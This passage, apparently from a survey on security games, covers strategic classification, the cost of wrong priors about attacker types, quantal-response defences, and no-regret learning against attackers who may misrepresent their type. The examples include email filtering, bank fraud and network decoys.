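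In another example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and people with at least 1.9 are qualified. If the learner reveals the best available bar, which is 2, everyone above 1 moves up to it and her accuracy is 55%. But if people believe the bar is at 1.8 with probability 0.9 and at 2 with probability 0.1, she gets every decision right by telling them nothing. Unqualified people who start below 1.8 go no further than 1.8, and those who start above it stay where they are because the extra 0.1 chance of acceptance isn't worth the move to 2, so only the qualified reach 2.

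Vagueness can also stop people from gaming the classifier at all. If they think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere in a range wider than 1, the extra chance of acceptance never justifies moving up, so nobody does. But qualified people just below the learner's bar will then fail.

What she should reveal therefore depends on which errors matter to her. When the bar is a cutoff on a single score, Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the best way to avoid rejecting qualified people. If she cares only about not accepting unqualified ones, revealing nothing is at least as good as revealing everything, though a partial announcement may be better than either. Finding the announcement that gives the highest accuracy is NP-hard for a general prior. If the prior gives n possible bars equal probability, an algorithm can find it in time proportional to n³.

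*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) shows that withholding the current classifier can make the learner's results worse when people respond to a weighted average of past ones instead. Cohen and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of learning from experience, because its prior doesn't have to match how the learner has behaved.

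It also leaves out what people could infer from the announcement. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, an applicant would ask why the learner chose to announce "0.1 or 0.5". Cohen and colleagues note that a learner would never set her bar below the true standard, which is 0.3 in this example. An applicant who knows the standard can therefore rule out 0.1 and conclude that the bar is 0.5. The unqualified applicant then moves to 0.5, and the learner accepts him just as if she had announced the exact bar. The same reasoning rules out a bar of 1.8 in the other example, where the standard is 1.9.

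## What a wrong prior costs

Cohen and colleagues' learner could benefit when applicants held the wrong prior about her, but a defender's own prior can also be wrong. She may give the right attacker types the wrong odds, misjudge what one of them gains from an attack, assume that he always picks his best option, or leave out a type. If she commits first, a small error in the odds can lower her payoff only slightly. A small error about payoffs can lower it almost as much as a large one.

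### Two routes into a network

Suppose attackers can reach a defender's servers by two routes. She flags a share a of the sessions on route A and a share b of those on route B. An attacker gains nothing if she flags him. Otherwise, type 1 gains 10 on route A and 4 on route B, while type 2 gains 2 on A and 8 on B. Her loss from an attack equals the attacker's gain, and false alarms cost her 3a + 4b. Each type sees a and b and takes the route that pays him more. If a share p of attackers are type 1, her expected cost is

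p · max{10(1 − a), 4(1 − b)} + (1 − p) · max{2(1 − a), 8(1 − b)} + 3a + 4b

This function consists of flat pieces, so she can always find a best choice at a corner, and only three corners are ever best. If p is below 0.25, she should leave route A open and flag 75% of the sessions on B. Between 0.25 and 0.7, she should flag everything. Above 0.7, she should flag 60% of the sessions on A and leave B open. The table also includes the choice that minimises her largest regret.

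| Defence (a, b) | Cost against type 1 | Cost against type 2 | Cost if p = 0.1 | Cost if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.75), best for p below 0.25 | 13 | 5 | 5.8 | 12.2 |
| (1, 1), best for p from 0.25 to 0.7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| (0.6, 0), best for p above 0.7 | 5.8 | 9.8 | 9.4 | 6.2 |
| (0.9, 0.975), minimax regret | 7.6 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 7.5 |

A defender who believes that p is 0.1 when it is really 0.9 loses 12.2, about twice the 6.2 she would lose if she knew the true value. If she believes p is 0.4 and it is really 0.6, the mistake doesn't increase her loss, because flagging everything is best in both cases. Near a value of p where the best defence changes, her defence can be completely wrong and add almost nothing to her loss. For example, if she believes p is 0.24 and it is really 0.26, she leaves route A open when she should flag every session on it, and loses 7.08 instead of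 7.

Under the worst-case rule, the defender flags everything and loses 7 whichever type attacks. Minimax regret allows a slightly higher worst-case loss, and her loss is then 1.8 above the best possible against either type. A defender who trusts her estimate that the share of type 1 attackers is 0.1 loses 1.2 less than under the worst-case rule if she is right. She still does better than under that rule if the true share is below 0.25, but she loses 6 more if every attacker is type 1.

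### A limit on the damage from wrong odds

The same reasoning gives a limit for any game in which the defender commits first. Let C(x, θ) be her cost when she plays x and type θ responds. Type θ can see x, so he doesn't care what she believes, and her expected cost Σ p(θ) C(x, θ) is linear in the true prior p. Suppose she believes q instead. She plays x_q, the best defence under q, when she should have played x_p. Her loss from the mistake is

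Σ p(θ) [C(x_q, θ) − C(x_p, θ)]

If q were true, x_q would cost no more than x_p, so the same sum with q in place of p is zero or negative. Subtracting it can only make the expression larger:

loss ≤ Σ (p(θ) − q(θ)) [C(x_q, θ) − C(x_p, θ)] ≤ R · Σ |p(θ) − q(θ)|

where R is the difference between her highest and lowest possible costs. Halving the errors in the odds therefore halves the limit on her loss.

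In the two-route game, costs range from 5 to 14, so R = 9. Confusing 0.1 with 0.9 is an error of 0.8 for each type, which gives a limit of 14.4. She actually loses 6 by believing 0.1 when the truth is 0.9. The middle expression is closer, at 0.8 × 7.2 + 0.8 × 4.8 = 9.6. It equals the loss from this mistake plus the loss from the opposite one, so she would lose 3.6 by believing 0.9 when the truth is 0.1. Underestimating the probability of type 1 is the worse error here because he does more damage on an open route.

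No smaller multiple of R would work for every game. Suppose there are two types of attacker, and each of two defences stops a different type completely but lets the other do damage R. A defender who thinks the types are equally common may choose either defence. If she picks the one that stops only 45% of attackers, her expected damage is 0.55R, which is 0.1R more than with the other defence. The errors in her two probabilities are 0.05 each, so they also add up to 0.1.

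The limit is often far too high when attacker types resemble each other. Moving 10% of the prior from one attacker to another with nearly identical payoffs hardly changes the learner's cost, but it affects the limit as much as moving it to an attacker with opposite payoffs.

### When the attacker reacts to her prior

If both sides move simultaneously, attackers respond to the defence they expect, which depends on the prior they think she holds. The argument above then fails, because x_q is her best choice only against the responses attackers make when they expect x_q, and it need not beat x_p when they expect x_p.

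In the one-message regression game, where half of the senders never edit and half are determined (c = 4), a learner who wrongly believes that nobody edits uses ordinary ridge regression. If the senders know what she believes, the mistake helps her: her cost is 0.398, compared with 0.412 under the right prior. If they think she has the right prior, her cost is slightly higher than it would be under that prior. A learner who wrongly believes that every sender is determined sets her weight at about 1.21. If the senders know this, her cost rises to 0.51.

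The limit does apply to the game that Roussillon and Loiseau studied, and to the two-route game if both sides move simultaneously. In both games, one side's gain is the other's loss except for false alarms, so an attacker who expects the wrong defence can only reduce his own payoff and the harm he does to the defender.

For regression, strong monotonicity provides a different kind of limit. Guo and colleagues assume it for their algorithm for finite priors, and also assume that no gradient is ever larger than some constant G. Let (w_p, σ_p) and (w_q, σ_q) be the equilibria under the true prior and the wrong one. The argument resembles the proof of uniqueness:

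1. Apply the strong-monotonicity inequality to the two equilibria, with averages over p. Since (w_p, σ_p) is an equilibrium under p, the terms that contain its gradients can only tighten the inequality, so they can go.
2. The attacker's remaining terms can go for the same reason. Each type's edits in σ_q are his best response to w_q whatever the odds of meeting him.
3. That leaves the learner's gradient at (w_q, σ_q), averaged over p. Averaged over q, it would show that she can't gain by moving from w_q towards w_p. The two averages differ by at most G · Σ |p(θ) − q(θ)|.

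If λ is the strong-monotonicity constant, this gives

‖w_q − w_p‖ ≤ (G/λ) · Σ |p(θ) − q(θ)|

Her weights therefore can't jump when the odds change slightly. In the one-message game, which satisfies monotonicity only near its equilibrium, the weight is 0.93 if she believes a quarter of senders are determined, 0.97 if half are and 1.04 if three-quarters are. The inequality limits how far the equilibrium moves but doesn't determine whether that helps or hurts her.

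### Beliefs about beliefs

So far, only the attacker has had private information. In *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games*, Kajii and Morris (1998) consider games in which any player may have some. They call a second prior strategically close to the first if, for any bounded payoffs and any equilibrium under the first prior, the second prior has an approximate equilibrium that gives every player nearly the same payoff. They prove that the second prior is strategically close to the first exactly when two conditions hold. The priors must give similar probabilities to every event. It must also be very likely that the players have approximate common knowledge that the priors give similar conditional probabilities, which are the beliefs players form after learning their own types.

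The second condition adds nothing if only the attacker has types and both priors give each type a positive probability. The learner's belief is then the prior, and each attacker type is certain of both players' types under either prior. The condition matters when both sides have private information. Suppose two email providers, A and B, can share their blocklists. Each gains 1 if both share and loses 2 if it shares alone. There is a 1% chance that the law forbids A to share, and only A knows whether it does. If A may share, its server automatically notifies B's server, which confirms receipt, and A's server confirms that, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

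Sharing is worthwhile only if the other provider is at least two-thirds likely to share. If B receives nothing, it is slightly more likely that the law forbids A to share than that the first message got lost, so B doesn't share. If A sends a message and gets no reply, its message is slightly more likely to have been lost than B's reply, so A thinks B probably received nothing and doesn't share either. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so the providers never share, even though about 98% of the time A is allowed to and B knows it. If both were certain that A could share, sharing would be an equilibrium.

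Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, call an equilibrium robust if small doubts can't destroy it in this way, meaning that every game whose payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour. It is enough for the original game to have a unique correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying. Zero-sum games with a single Nash equilibrium meet this condition. So do detection games that would be zero-sum without false alarms, as long as their equilibrium is unique and the attacker can't influence the loss from those alarms. The blocklist problem arises because the two providers need to coordinate, which a detector and an attacker don't.

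Other work measures closeness by what players can observe instead of by their priors. *Proximity of Information in Games with Incomplete Information* finds that making only small changes to each player's information doesn't guarantee small changes in the group's behaviour, and defines closeness through the players' common beliefs. *Payoff Continuity in Games of Incomplete Information Across Models of Knowledge* (Kambhampati, 2023) shows that this approach is equivalent to Kajii and Morris's.

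### Small errors about payoffs

Now suppose the odds are right but a payoff is wrong. In the two-route game, let p be 0.9 and let type 1 gain 12 on route A instead of the 10 the defender assumes. She flags 60% of the sessions there and loses 6.92. With the right figure, she would have flagged two-thirds and lost 6.4. If she is wrong about each payoff by at most δ, the loss under any defence changes by at most δ, so her errors add at most 2δ to her loss.

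This works because her loss equals his gain. The email provider who can scan either attachments or links has no such protection. Her loss jumps when malware senders switch to links, so a small error in her prior can raise it sharply. If she faces only malware senders and checks attachments 75% of the time, believing that a missed attachment is worth 3 to them when it is worth 2.99, she loses 4.5 instead of 2.51.

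The margin that protects her against near-optimal responses also protects her if she overestimates the senders' payoff. If she checks attachments 74% of the time, she loses 2.6 but is protected against overestimates of up to 5%.

### Ties and attackers who make mistakes

At a checking rate of 75%, malware senders are indifferent between attachments and links. Two of the best defences in the two-route game also leave one type indifferent. Such ties are common in optimal defences because a defender often gains by adjusting her defence right up to the point where the attacker would switch. A tie is harmless if she loses the same amount at each tied target. Otherwise, the strong Stackelberg convention is to assume that the attacker picks the tied target she prefers.

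Rahman and colleagues calculated what happens if he doesn't. Their attacker follows a quantal response, so he picks better targets more often but sometimes makes mistakes. If target j has an expected payoff of Uⱼ for him, he attacks it with probability

exp(λUⱼ) / Σₖ exp(λUₖ)

Here λ measures his rationality. At λ = 0 he chooses at random, and as λ grows he comes close to always choosing a best target. Tied targets have equal payoffs, so the formula gives them equal probabilities at every λ. As λ increases, the probability of every worse target shrinks to zero. If D_t is the defender's payoff when he attacks tied target t, her expected payoff approaches the plain average of the D_t, whereas under the strong convention she counts on the largest one. The convention therefore overstates the value of her defence by

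(largest D_t) − (average D_t)

The email provider at 75% expects to lose 2.5 but loses the average of 2.5 and 4.5, which is 3.5.

He chooses one target over another in the ratio exp(λ × payoff difference), so a tiny change by her is not enough to break the tie, although the usual defence of the convention assumes it is. At λ = 10, a difference of 0.01 makes him only about 10% more likely to choose attachments than links. She needs a difference of 0.22 to make attachments nine times as likely as links.

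A defence that is optimal against a quantal attacker forms a quantal Stackelberg equilibrium with his response. This equilibrium needs no rule for ties, because the attacker's probabilities change smoothly with the defence. Against senders with λ = 10, the provider does best to check attachments about 71% of the time, which reduces her loss by 0.37, from 3.50 to 3.13. If the senders never make mistakes, checking at that rate increases her loss by 0.41, from 2.50 to 2.91.

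Rahman and colleagues tested the idea on decoys in simulated networks of 8 and 16 machines, where the attacker picks one machine. They based the payoffs on eight real software vulnerabilities, which they scored with two versions of CVSS, a standard system for rating severity. The larger network contains duplicates, such as three servers with the same flaw, and at the optimum the attacker is often indifferent between machines.

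The first experiment varied the attacker's rationality and the defender's guess about it. With six values for each in four games, this made 144 comparisons. The quantal defence beat the strong Stackelberg defence in all of them, but by widely varying amounts. In the 16-machine game with version 3 scores, the advantage was between 0.03 and 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1%. Five machines tied as the attacker's best target, and the defender's payoffs at those five differed by only 1.3 points. With version 2 scores, nine machines tied, with defender payoffs from −63.1 to −91.7. The defender expected −63.1 from the Stackelberg defence but got about −80. A quantal defence designed for λ = 2 got −65.5 against an attacker with that rationality.

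The 144 comparisons are not all independent, because most of them measure the same loss from the same tie. Even at λ = 0.5, the lowest rationality level in the grid, an attacker picks the best target more than 100 times as often as one that is 10 points worse. In the game with version 3 scores, the Stackelberg defence scored between −77.45 and −77.41 at every rationality level.

The paper's abstract also reports gains of 46% to 175%. These figures come from a separate test, which varied rewards and costs across 25 configurations of the 16-machine game, and they don't describe the 144 comparisons. The quantal defence won in all 25 configurations. But each configuration has its own payoff scale, and a percentage gain depends on where zero falls on that scale. An improvement from −77.45 to −77.26 is a gain of 0.2%. If every payoff were 77 points higher, the same improvement would be a gain of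 42%. The percentages therefore can't be read as a reduction in real damage.

To see what happens if the attacker doesn't follow the quantal formula at all, the researchers tested the defence for λ = 2 against 18 simulated attackers. It beat the Stackelberg defence against 12 of them, including some with normally distributed errors and some who accept any nearly optimal target. Its largest advantage, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who picks the nearly optimal target that is worst for the defender. It roughly tied against two attackers who choose almost or entirely at random. Against four who mostly or always pick one best target, it lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points, so with these payoffs the defender gives up little for the protection.

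The defender also doesn't need to know λ precisely. Rahman and colleagues computed one defence that averages over a uniform prior on the six values and another that guards against the worst of them. In the game with version 3 scores, the reported results for these two defences were identical to two decimal places, and the defence for λ = 2 was within about 0.1 points of both.

A moderately rational attacker can be more dangerous than a perfectly rational one. In the 8-machine game with version 3 scores, the defender's best possible payoff was −47.34 against an attacker with rationality parameter λ = 0.1, −51.19 at λ = 0.5 and −48.94 against a perfectly rational attacker. So a defender who assumes perfect rationality to be safe may not be preparing for the worst case.

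These results all come from simulations in which the attacker moves once and learns nothing, and both networks have the same eight vulnerabilities. Rahman and colleagues took their guidance on realistic values of λ from experiments on physical security. Those values don't automatically carry over, because λ multiplies payoffs, so if every payoff is ten times larger, the same λ describes a much more precise attacker. The formula also treats mistakes about different targets as independent, which is doubtful for identical servers.

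### When a wrong model helps

In the regression game, a wrong prior could help a learner who couldn't commit. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) found a similar effect for a leader who commits to a plan and later revises it. They studied the control of vehicles and robots, where a leader and a follower both influence a shared state over several steps.

In one example, the state is a single number that grows by 70% at each step unless the players push it back towards zero. The leader's penalty depends on the size of the state and of her own pushes. She announces a plan for five steps, the follower responds, and after three steps she makes a new plan for the rest. In one version she knows the follower's penalties, and in the other she believes throughout that his penalty for pushing is about half its true size.

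| Leader's cost | Right model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| First three steps | 1,443.2 | 1,227.7 |
| Rest, after the new plan | 50.7 | 162.9 |
| Total | 1,493.9 | 1,390.6 |
| Total if she had kept the first plan | about 1,650 | about 1,920 |

(The last row follows from the published controls, which are rounded.)

With the wrong model, she expects the follower to make most of the effort and announces a plan in which she does little. He responds by pushing much harder, 13.4 instead of 7.5 in the first step. Three steps later, she abandons the plan. The last row shows that the right model would have been better if she had kept to the plan. The follower never anticipates the change, though an attacker who had seen a defender do this before probably would.

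Wrong beliefs can help the leader even if she never revises anything. In a second example, both players follow rules that set each push according to the current state, and a wrong model lowers the leader's cost from 347.2 to 299.4. She chooses the rule for each step treating the later rules as fixed, so the full sequence may not be the best one. She wrongly expects the follower to do the work, so she does almost nothing, which forces him to do more. Committing to do almost nothing would have lowered her cost, and the mistake has the same effect.

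Neither example contradicts the limit on losses from wrong odds. The derivation of that limit also shows that no prior does better than the right one if the defender chooses one defence from all those available and keeps it. The examples also give her no reason to prefer a wrong model, since she can't tell in advance which errors will help. Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues ran sets of 1,000 simulations in which the leader had to avoid a follower who might be following her, avoiding her or ignoring her. Wrong models sometimes gave the lowest cost in the first two cases but never in the third. On average, the right model came much closer to the lowest cost than the wrong ones did.

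### A type missing from the list

Leaving out a type of attacker gives that type a probability of zero. If the type makes up a share s of attackers and the defender scales up the other probabilities to compensate, the absolute errors in her probabilities add up to 2s, so her loss is at most 2s × R. But R now has to include the damage that this type can do, and she can't estimate that for a type she hasn't thought of.

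Suppose the two-route defender believes that 10% of attackers are type 1 and the rest are type 2, so she leaves route A open. In fact, 10% of attackers are a third type, who gains 30 on route A and nothing on B, and the other 90% are split between types 1 and 2 as she believes. Her expected loss is 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 33 = 8.52, whereas she would lose 7 by flagging everything. Her defence is worse than flagging everything once the third type's share exceeds about 4.4%.

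Types with zero probability also cause problems in the theory of nearby priors. In a comment on *Payoff Continuity in Incomplete Information Games*, Rothschild found that a central proof by Kajii and Morris fails for these types, and corrected it. Bayes' rule doesn't determine what such a type believes, because applying it would mean dividing by zero. Rothschild also warned that behaviour can be highly sensitive to the prior a modeller assumes, since the two conditions for priors to count as close are strict.

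The worst-case rule helps against the third type only because it happens to close the route he wants. If he used a route C that she doesn't monitor, he would get his full gain under every defence in the table.

She can instead reserve some probability for an attacker she hasn't identified. If she gives 5% to someone who gains 30 on route A, she flags everything. This raises her loss by 1.2 if no such attacker exists and lowers it by 1.52 if such attackers make up 10% of the total. But she has to invent the payoff, and if she had guessed 20 instead of 30, the same 5% would not have changed her defence.

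## Learning the attacker's type from repeated attacks

A defender who faces many attacks can use a record of past attacks instead of guessing. In the two-route game, she needs to know only the share p of attackers who are type 1, which she can estimate from a list of past attackers. Whether such a list can replace a prior depends on what she sees after each attack and on whether an attacker gains by misleading her.

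### Regret over many rounds

In the standard model, each of T rounds brings a new attacker. The defender commits to a strategy x_t, chance draws the attacker's type from fixed odds, and he plays his best response. Her regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σ_t [C(x_t) − C(x*)]

where C(x) is her expected cost under the true odds and x* is the best fixed commitment, the one she would have chosen had she known the whole game. An algorithm is "no-regret" if R_T grows more slowly than T, so that her average loss per round approaches the best possible.

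After each round she may learn the attacker's type (type feedback) or only what he did (action feedback). A bank has type feedback if it finds out through an investigation who was behind each fraud, and action feedback if it knows only which payments were fraudulent.

When she knows the payoffs and sees the attacker's type after each attack, the limit on the loss from wrong odds also bounds her loss as she learns. After t attacks, the typical error in her estimate of p is at most 0.5/√t. In the two-route game, where her losses span a range of 9, her expected loss from that error is at most 9/√t. Over T attacks, the total is at most about 18√T, so over 10,000 attacks it is at most about 1,800, or 0.18 per attack.

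She usually does much better than that. If p is 0.5, flagging everything is best, as it is for any p between 0.25 and 0.7. After 20 attacks, the chance that her estimate is outside this range is less than 3%. But if p is very close to 0.25, she may need thousands of attacks to find out which side it is on. Because of such cases, no algorithm can guarantee a rate better than √T.

### Known payoffs and unknown odds

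In *Commitment Without Regrets*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015) considered a harder problem in which an adversary can pick the whole sequence of types, so they need not follow fixed odds. The benchmark is the best single commitment against that sequence. The defender still knows every type's payoffs. Personnat and colleagues say this line of work achieves a regret of √T times a polynomial in the number of types.

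Such an adversary can repeatedly mislead a defender who always plays what would have been best so far, so she has to change her strategy gradually. Her loss is linear within each best-response region, so she needs to consider only the regions' corners. The email provider, for example, can choose among checking attachments 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% of the time, or at rates just beside these. For N such options, standard algorithms that slowly move probability towards options with better records have a regret of order √(T log N).

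Personnat and colleagues study a defender who faces n attackers at once, each with K possible types and A possible attacks. No attacker's payoff depends on what the other attackers do. When types are drawn from a fixed distribution and the defender sees them after each round (type feedback), the simple rule of playing whatever would have been best against the types seen so far works.

Learning the odds of every combination of types looks hopeless. With 20 attackers of four types each, there are about a trillion combinations, and the obvious analysis gives a regret of about a million times √T. But she doesn't need those odds. She needs only the average cost of each commitment, which she can estimate well from far fewer observations. For L defender actions, this gives a regret of order

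√(L · T · log(nKAT))

With two defender actions, three possible attacks and 10,000 rounds, the factor in front of √T falls from a million to about 5, ignoring constants. The number of attackers and the number of types affect this factor only through the logarithm.

Action feedback is harder because what the defender learns depends on what she plays. If an email provider checks attachments between 25% and 75% of the time, malware senders use attachments and phishers use links, so each attack reveals the attacker's type. At any other rate, both types use the same method, and the provider learns nothing about how likely each type is.

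Personnat and colleagues' algorithm for this case treats each best-response region like a slot machine with an unknown payout. It estimates the best payoff available in each region and adds a bonus that shrinks the more often she has played there, then picks the region with the highest total. The number of regions now enters the regret directly:

√(n^L · K^L · A^(2L) · L · T · log T)

In the same example, the factor in front of √T is about 3,000. An alternative method has regret K^n √T log T, which is better for a single attacker but has a factor of about 10 trillion for these 20. The slot-machine method also wastes information by ignoring what one region reveals about another. For example, the email provider could learn the odds in the middle interval and use them to evaluate the other two.

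### Unknown payoffs as well

These algorithms require a complete list of types and the payoffs of each. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2026) drops that requirement, and what can be learned then depends crucially on the kind of feedback.

Seeing attackers' types can greatly shorten a defender's search. Suppose a detector has one setting between 0 and 1, and attackers come in two equally common types. Neither type attacks if the setting is within an unknown interval of width 0.001. Below the interval, the first type uses route A and the second uses route B. Above it, they swap. If the defender sees only the routes, attacks are equally likely on either route at any setting outside the interval. She can't tell whether to go up or down, so she may have to try about 1,000 settings. If she also sees the types, she can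 tell which way to go from a single attack and halve the remaining range each time, so she needs only about ten steps.

Bollini and colleagues prove that with action feedback, this kind of search can take about 4^B rounds, where B is the number of bits needed to write down the attackers' payoffs. At 32 bits, that is more than 10^19 rounds. In their abstract, they call no-regret learning unattainable in this setting, but their theorem is narrower. The number of rounds depends on the precision of the payoffs, and the theorem doesn't rule out success in an even longer game, though no real defender could wait that long. The bound is also for a worst case, in which only a tiny range of settings works at all.

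With type feedback, their algorithm succeeds. It works in stages, each with a tolerance ε that starts at 1/K:

1. Play any commitment still under consideration for about 1/ε² rounds and count how often each type appears. Keep the types whose estimated share is at least 2ε.
2. For each newly kept type, find the boundaries at which it switches from one attack to another. To test a commitment, repeat it until that type turns up, which takes about 1/ε rounds.
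3. Use the estimated shares and the boundaries to calculate the payoff of every remaining commitment. Discard those that are clearly too low.
4. Halve ε and start again with what is left.

Step 1 can safely ignore rare types because each makes up at most 3ε of attackers, so omitting them all changes the estimated payoff by at most 3Kε. Step 3 keeps an optimal commitment and removes any whose payoff is more than 14Kε below the optimum. When ε is small, a stage lasts about 1/ε² rounds and the loss is about Kε per round, or K/ε in total. Halving ε makes the stage four times as long but only doubles its loss, which is why the total loss grows as √T.

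The published bound is K²√T plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of T. For a fixed number of defender actions, that term is polynomial in the number of types, the number of attacks and B. It is exponential in the number of defender actions, which is unavoidable even with one type.

So a long record of attacks can replace both the prior and the list of payoffs, but only if someone labels each attack with the attacker's type. This requirement is demanding when nobody knows the types in advance, because the algorithm still has to identify repeat attacks by the same type.

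### Updating a detector after each message

For classifiers, there can be far fewer unknowns. In the game Roussillon and Loiseau studied, the defender only has to choose a limit on the expected gain of each of the m attacker types. Their online method updates these m limits after each message, and its regret doesn't depend on the number of possible data vectors.

The defender can adjust the limits by gradient descent, since the loss from each message is convex in them. She moves them a small step in the direction that would have reduced that loss. After an attack by type i, she lowers G_i by one step. After a legitimate message that she flags with positive probability, she raises the limit responsible, by more if false alarms cause large losses.

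Take the bank that faces equal numbers of spenders and testers, and suppose the spenders' limit starts above €100. For every attack, spenders' frauds lower the limit by 0.5 steps on average and honest large payments raise it by 120/400 = 0.3 steps, so it drifts down. Just below €100, the bank starts flagging medium payments, and honest medium payments can raise the limit by up to another 40/100 = 0.4 steps, so it settles near €100. The testers' limit settles near €40 in the same way. The bank would have calculated these same limits as the best ones if it had started with the correct prior.

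The regret of such a method is at most D · S · √T, where D is the greatest distance between two choices of limits and S is the steepest slope of the cost of a message. If each of the m limits can vary by b euros, D is b√m. The number of possible messages does not affect the bound unless it changes S.

After each fraud, the bank must know which limit to lower. If it mistakes every tester for a spender, the limits end up at €20 for spenders and €80 for testers. The bank then stops flagging small payments, which is what testers want.

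### A posterior over the odds

A defender with only a few observations may not want to rely on the observed share of each type. In *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (Tao and Xu, 2026), each player starts with a prior over the type distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule. Players can have different priors, but everyone knows everyone else's. All types become public at the end of each round.

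The model separates uncertainty about which type comes next from uncertainty about how common each type is. More data reduce only the second kind, and a player can be more cautious about one kind than the other. The player first evaluates the risk from the opponents' types for each possible set of type probabilities, then evaluates how that result varies over the posterior.

In the two-route game, suppose the defender initially considers all values of p equally likely, then sees ten attackers, one of them type 1. Her posterior mean for p is 1/6, and her expected loss is 6.33 if she leaves route A open, compared with 7 if she flags everything. A defender who cares only about the mean leaves it open. A cautious defender might use the average over the worst fifth of her posterior, where p is about 0.33 and the loss is 7.6, so she flags everything. After 100 attackers, ten of them type 1, the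 same calculation gives a loss of about 6.2, so the cautious defender also leaves route A open. She becomes less cautious as evidence accumulates, unlike a defender who applies the worst-case rule over a fixed set.

Tao and Xu's guarantee applies after a finite number of rounds. They assume that, with high probability, the posterior's mean squared error after t rounds is below a bound that shrinks as a power of t. They then bound the distance between the players' current equilibrium strategies and those they would use if they knew the true odds. In the usual case, if the squared error falls as 1/t, the bound on this distance falls as 1/√t.

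The conditions are demanding. The players must already know a family of distributions that includes the true odds, so they cannot learn a type that the family omits. Each player's cost must be strongly convex in the player's own action, and that action must affect the cost more than the rivals' actions do. Tao and Xu apply the model to firms that compete on price. Such firms might eventually learn each other's costs from published accounts, but intruders don't publish accounts, so a defender can't learn their costs this way.

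### Posing as another type

All these guarantees assume that attackers respond only to the current commitment. This makes sense if each attack comes from a different person, who gains nothing by misleading the defender about later attacks. But an attacker who plans to return may accept a loss now so that the defender mistakes them for a different type.

Albert and colleagues study a single attacker whose type never changes and who cares about his total payoff over all rounds. One of their examples is easy to adapt to email. Each round, the provider checks either attachments or links and gains 1 if she checks the method the sender uses. Half of senders can profit only from attachments and half only from links. A sender gets 1 if she doesn't check his method and 0.5 if she does. With a fixed strategy, she gains 0.5 per round on average, or 5 over ten rounds.

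Albert and colleagues propose that she start by checking attachments and switch permanently to links as soon as the sender uses one. If both types act naturally, she gains 9.5 on average over ten rounds. With three or more rounds, however, an attachment sender does better by pretending at the start, although Albert and colleagues write that acting naturally is always a best response. Over ten rounds, he gets 5 if he never pretends. If he sends one useless link at the start, he gets nothing in that round and 9 afterwards, because she never checks attachments again. She then gains nothing from him and 4.5 on average across both types, less than if she had never tried to learn.

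She can fix this by making him lose more from pretending than he gains. Suppose she checks attachments for seven rounds, and checks links in the last three only if he used links at least four times in those seven. An attachment sender would now lose 2 to gain 1.5 by posing as a link sender, so he doesn't. A link sender would have to waste at least four rounds to avoid the switch, which isn't worth it either. Her average gain is 6.5. Learning still helps, but the test takes up most of the game.

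Albert and colleagues use the same principle for their general result. The defender plays her best fixed strategy until the last round, then changes it only if the attacker has consistently acted like a member of a particular group. This works in a long enough game if two conditions hold. Under the best fixed strategy, the group must choose different attacks from everyone else, so that other attackers lose payoff by imitating it. The best strategy against the group alone must also differ from her best fixed strategy.

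In games with random payoffs and five defender actions, the conditions held in 40 of 100 games with two attacker types and five possible attacks, and in 98 of 100 with five types and 15 attacks. These figures are lower bounds on how often learning can help (the paper calls them upper bounds), because learning can also help when the conditions fail. Real attackers may resemble each other more than randomly generated ones do. The gain in this proof also comes from a single round, so it may be tiny compared with the total.

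In some games, learning can't help. In the best-known example, a seller repeatedly offers a product to the same patient buyer. If she lowers the price after a refusal, a buyer who values the product highly will refuse in order to get the discount. No policy that adjusts the price to his behaviour earns more than the best fixed price. This result has led many researchers to assume short-sighted opponents, but Albert and colleagues argue that it is an exception.

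Their reply to the imitation objection relies heavily on commitment, meaning that the defender announces in advance how she will react to every history and the attacker believes her. In another of their examples, she averages 5.38 per round over two rounds by promising one type better treatment in the second round if he does what she wants in the first. The best fixed strategies would give her only 5.17 per round, even if she knew the type. If she can't make such promises, the attacker expects her to use whatever he reveals, so he reveals less, which economists call the ratchet effect.

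### Exploiting a defender who learns

A defender can also learn without any model of types by favouring the actions that would have given her the smallest total loss so far. She only needs to know what loss each action would have caused her in each round. But an attacker who knows that she learns this way can steer her choices.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) builds on earlier work showing that an attacker can always get about as much from a no-regret learner as he would by committing to a strategy first. Against many common learning algorithms, he can get far more by changing his behaviour over time. Ordinary regret doesn't capture this because it compares the learner's results only with those of a single fixed action.

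Suppose a provider spends 500 rounds checking attachments and catches 300 attacks. She then spends 500 rounds checking links and catches none, while checking images would have caught 300. No single method would have caught more than 300 over the whole period, so her ordinary regret is zero. Swap regret measures how many more attacks she would have caught if she had replaced one action with another every time she used it. Replacing links with images would have raised her catch from 300 to 600, so her swap regret is 300.

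If a learner's swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the attacker can't do noticeably better than by committing to one fixed strategy. Mansour and colleagues prove that low swap regret is also necessary for this guarantee. For any algorithm with swap regret R on some sequence, they construct a game in which the attacker gains R/2 more than by committing.

This defence is more complicated in their Bayesian version, where the learner, rather than the opponent, has a private type. For example, a provider's losses from false alarms may vary from day to day. Running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each type is not enough. Their method instead treats a plan for all types as a single action and measures regret over swaps between plans. Keeping this regret low is sufficient to limit the opponent, and Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners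 in First-Price Auctions*, later proved that it is also necessary under a mild condition. But the method soon requires a lot of computation, since three actions and four types already give 3^4 = 81 plans.

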